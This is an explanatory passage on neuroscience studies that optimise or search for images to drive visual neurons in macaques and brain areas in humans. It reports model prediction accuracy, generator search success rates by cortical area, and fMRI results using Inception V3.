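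On average, the neurons responded more strongly to their optimised images than to these patches, though the two often looked alike. The model predicted responses to ordinary photographs, optimised images and selected images equally well, with a correlation of 0.61 for each. Work by Geirhos and colleagues on artificial networks had raised the possibility that its predictions would be less accurate for optimised images. However, these neurons were among the best predicted in each session. Across all the recorded neurons, the correlation for photographs was 0.43.

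The search can also use a neuron's measured responses directly, without a model of them. In their 2026 study with two image generators, Wang and Ponce used the firing rates of neurons in macaques to choose each new batch of images. They counted a search as successful if the neuron fired significantly more in two consecutive later batches than in the first two.

| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
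|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferior temporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

For V1 neurons, searches among textures always succeeded, while searches restricted to realistic objects never did. A search may fail only because the generator cannot produce what the neuron responds to. A successful search shows that the response rose, but not that it reached its peak. Wang and Ponce found that some neurons had a bell-shaped tuning curve around the final image, as expected at a peak, while the responses of others were still rising.

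### Optimised images in human brain scans

Shinkle and Lescroart extended the approach to people using functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow and so averages over many neurons. They predicted the responses of each small volume of the brain from several layers of Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1, and optimised images for five visual areas. Images for an area that responds to faces contained eyes and mouths, and those for an area that responds to scenes looked like buildings and streets.

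The researchers showed the images to two people. In each person, four of the five areas responded more to images made for that area than to images made for the others. The difference was significant in three areas for one person and in one area for the other. In a separate group of four people, images optimised for other people's brains produced significantly higher responses in three of the five target areas. These comparisons between images made for different areas show that the images are specific to an area. To find out whether the images produce close to an area's peak response, the researchers would also have to show the photographs that drive that area most.
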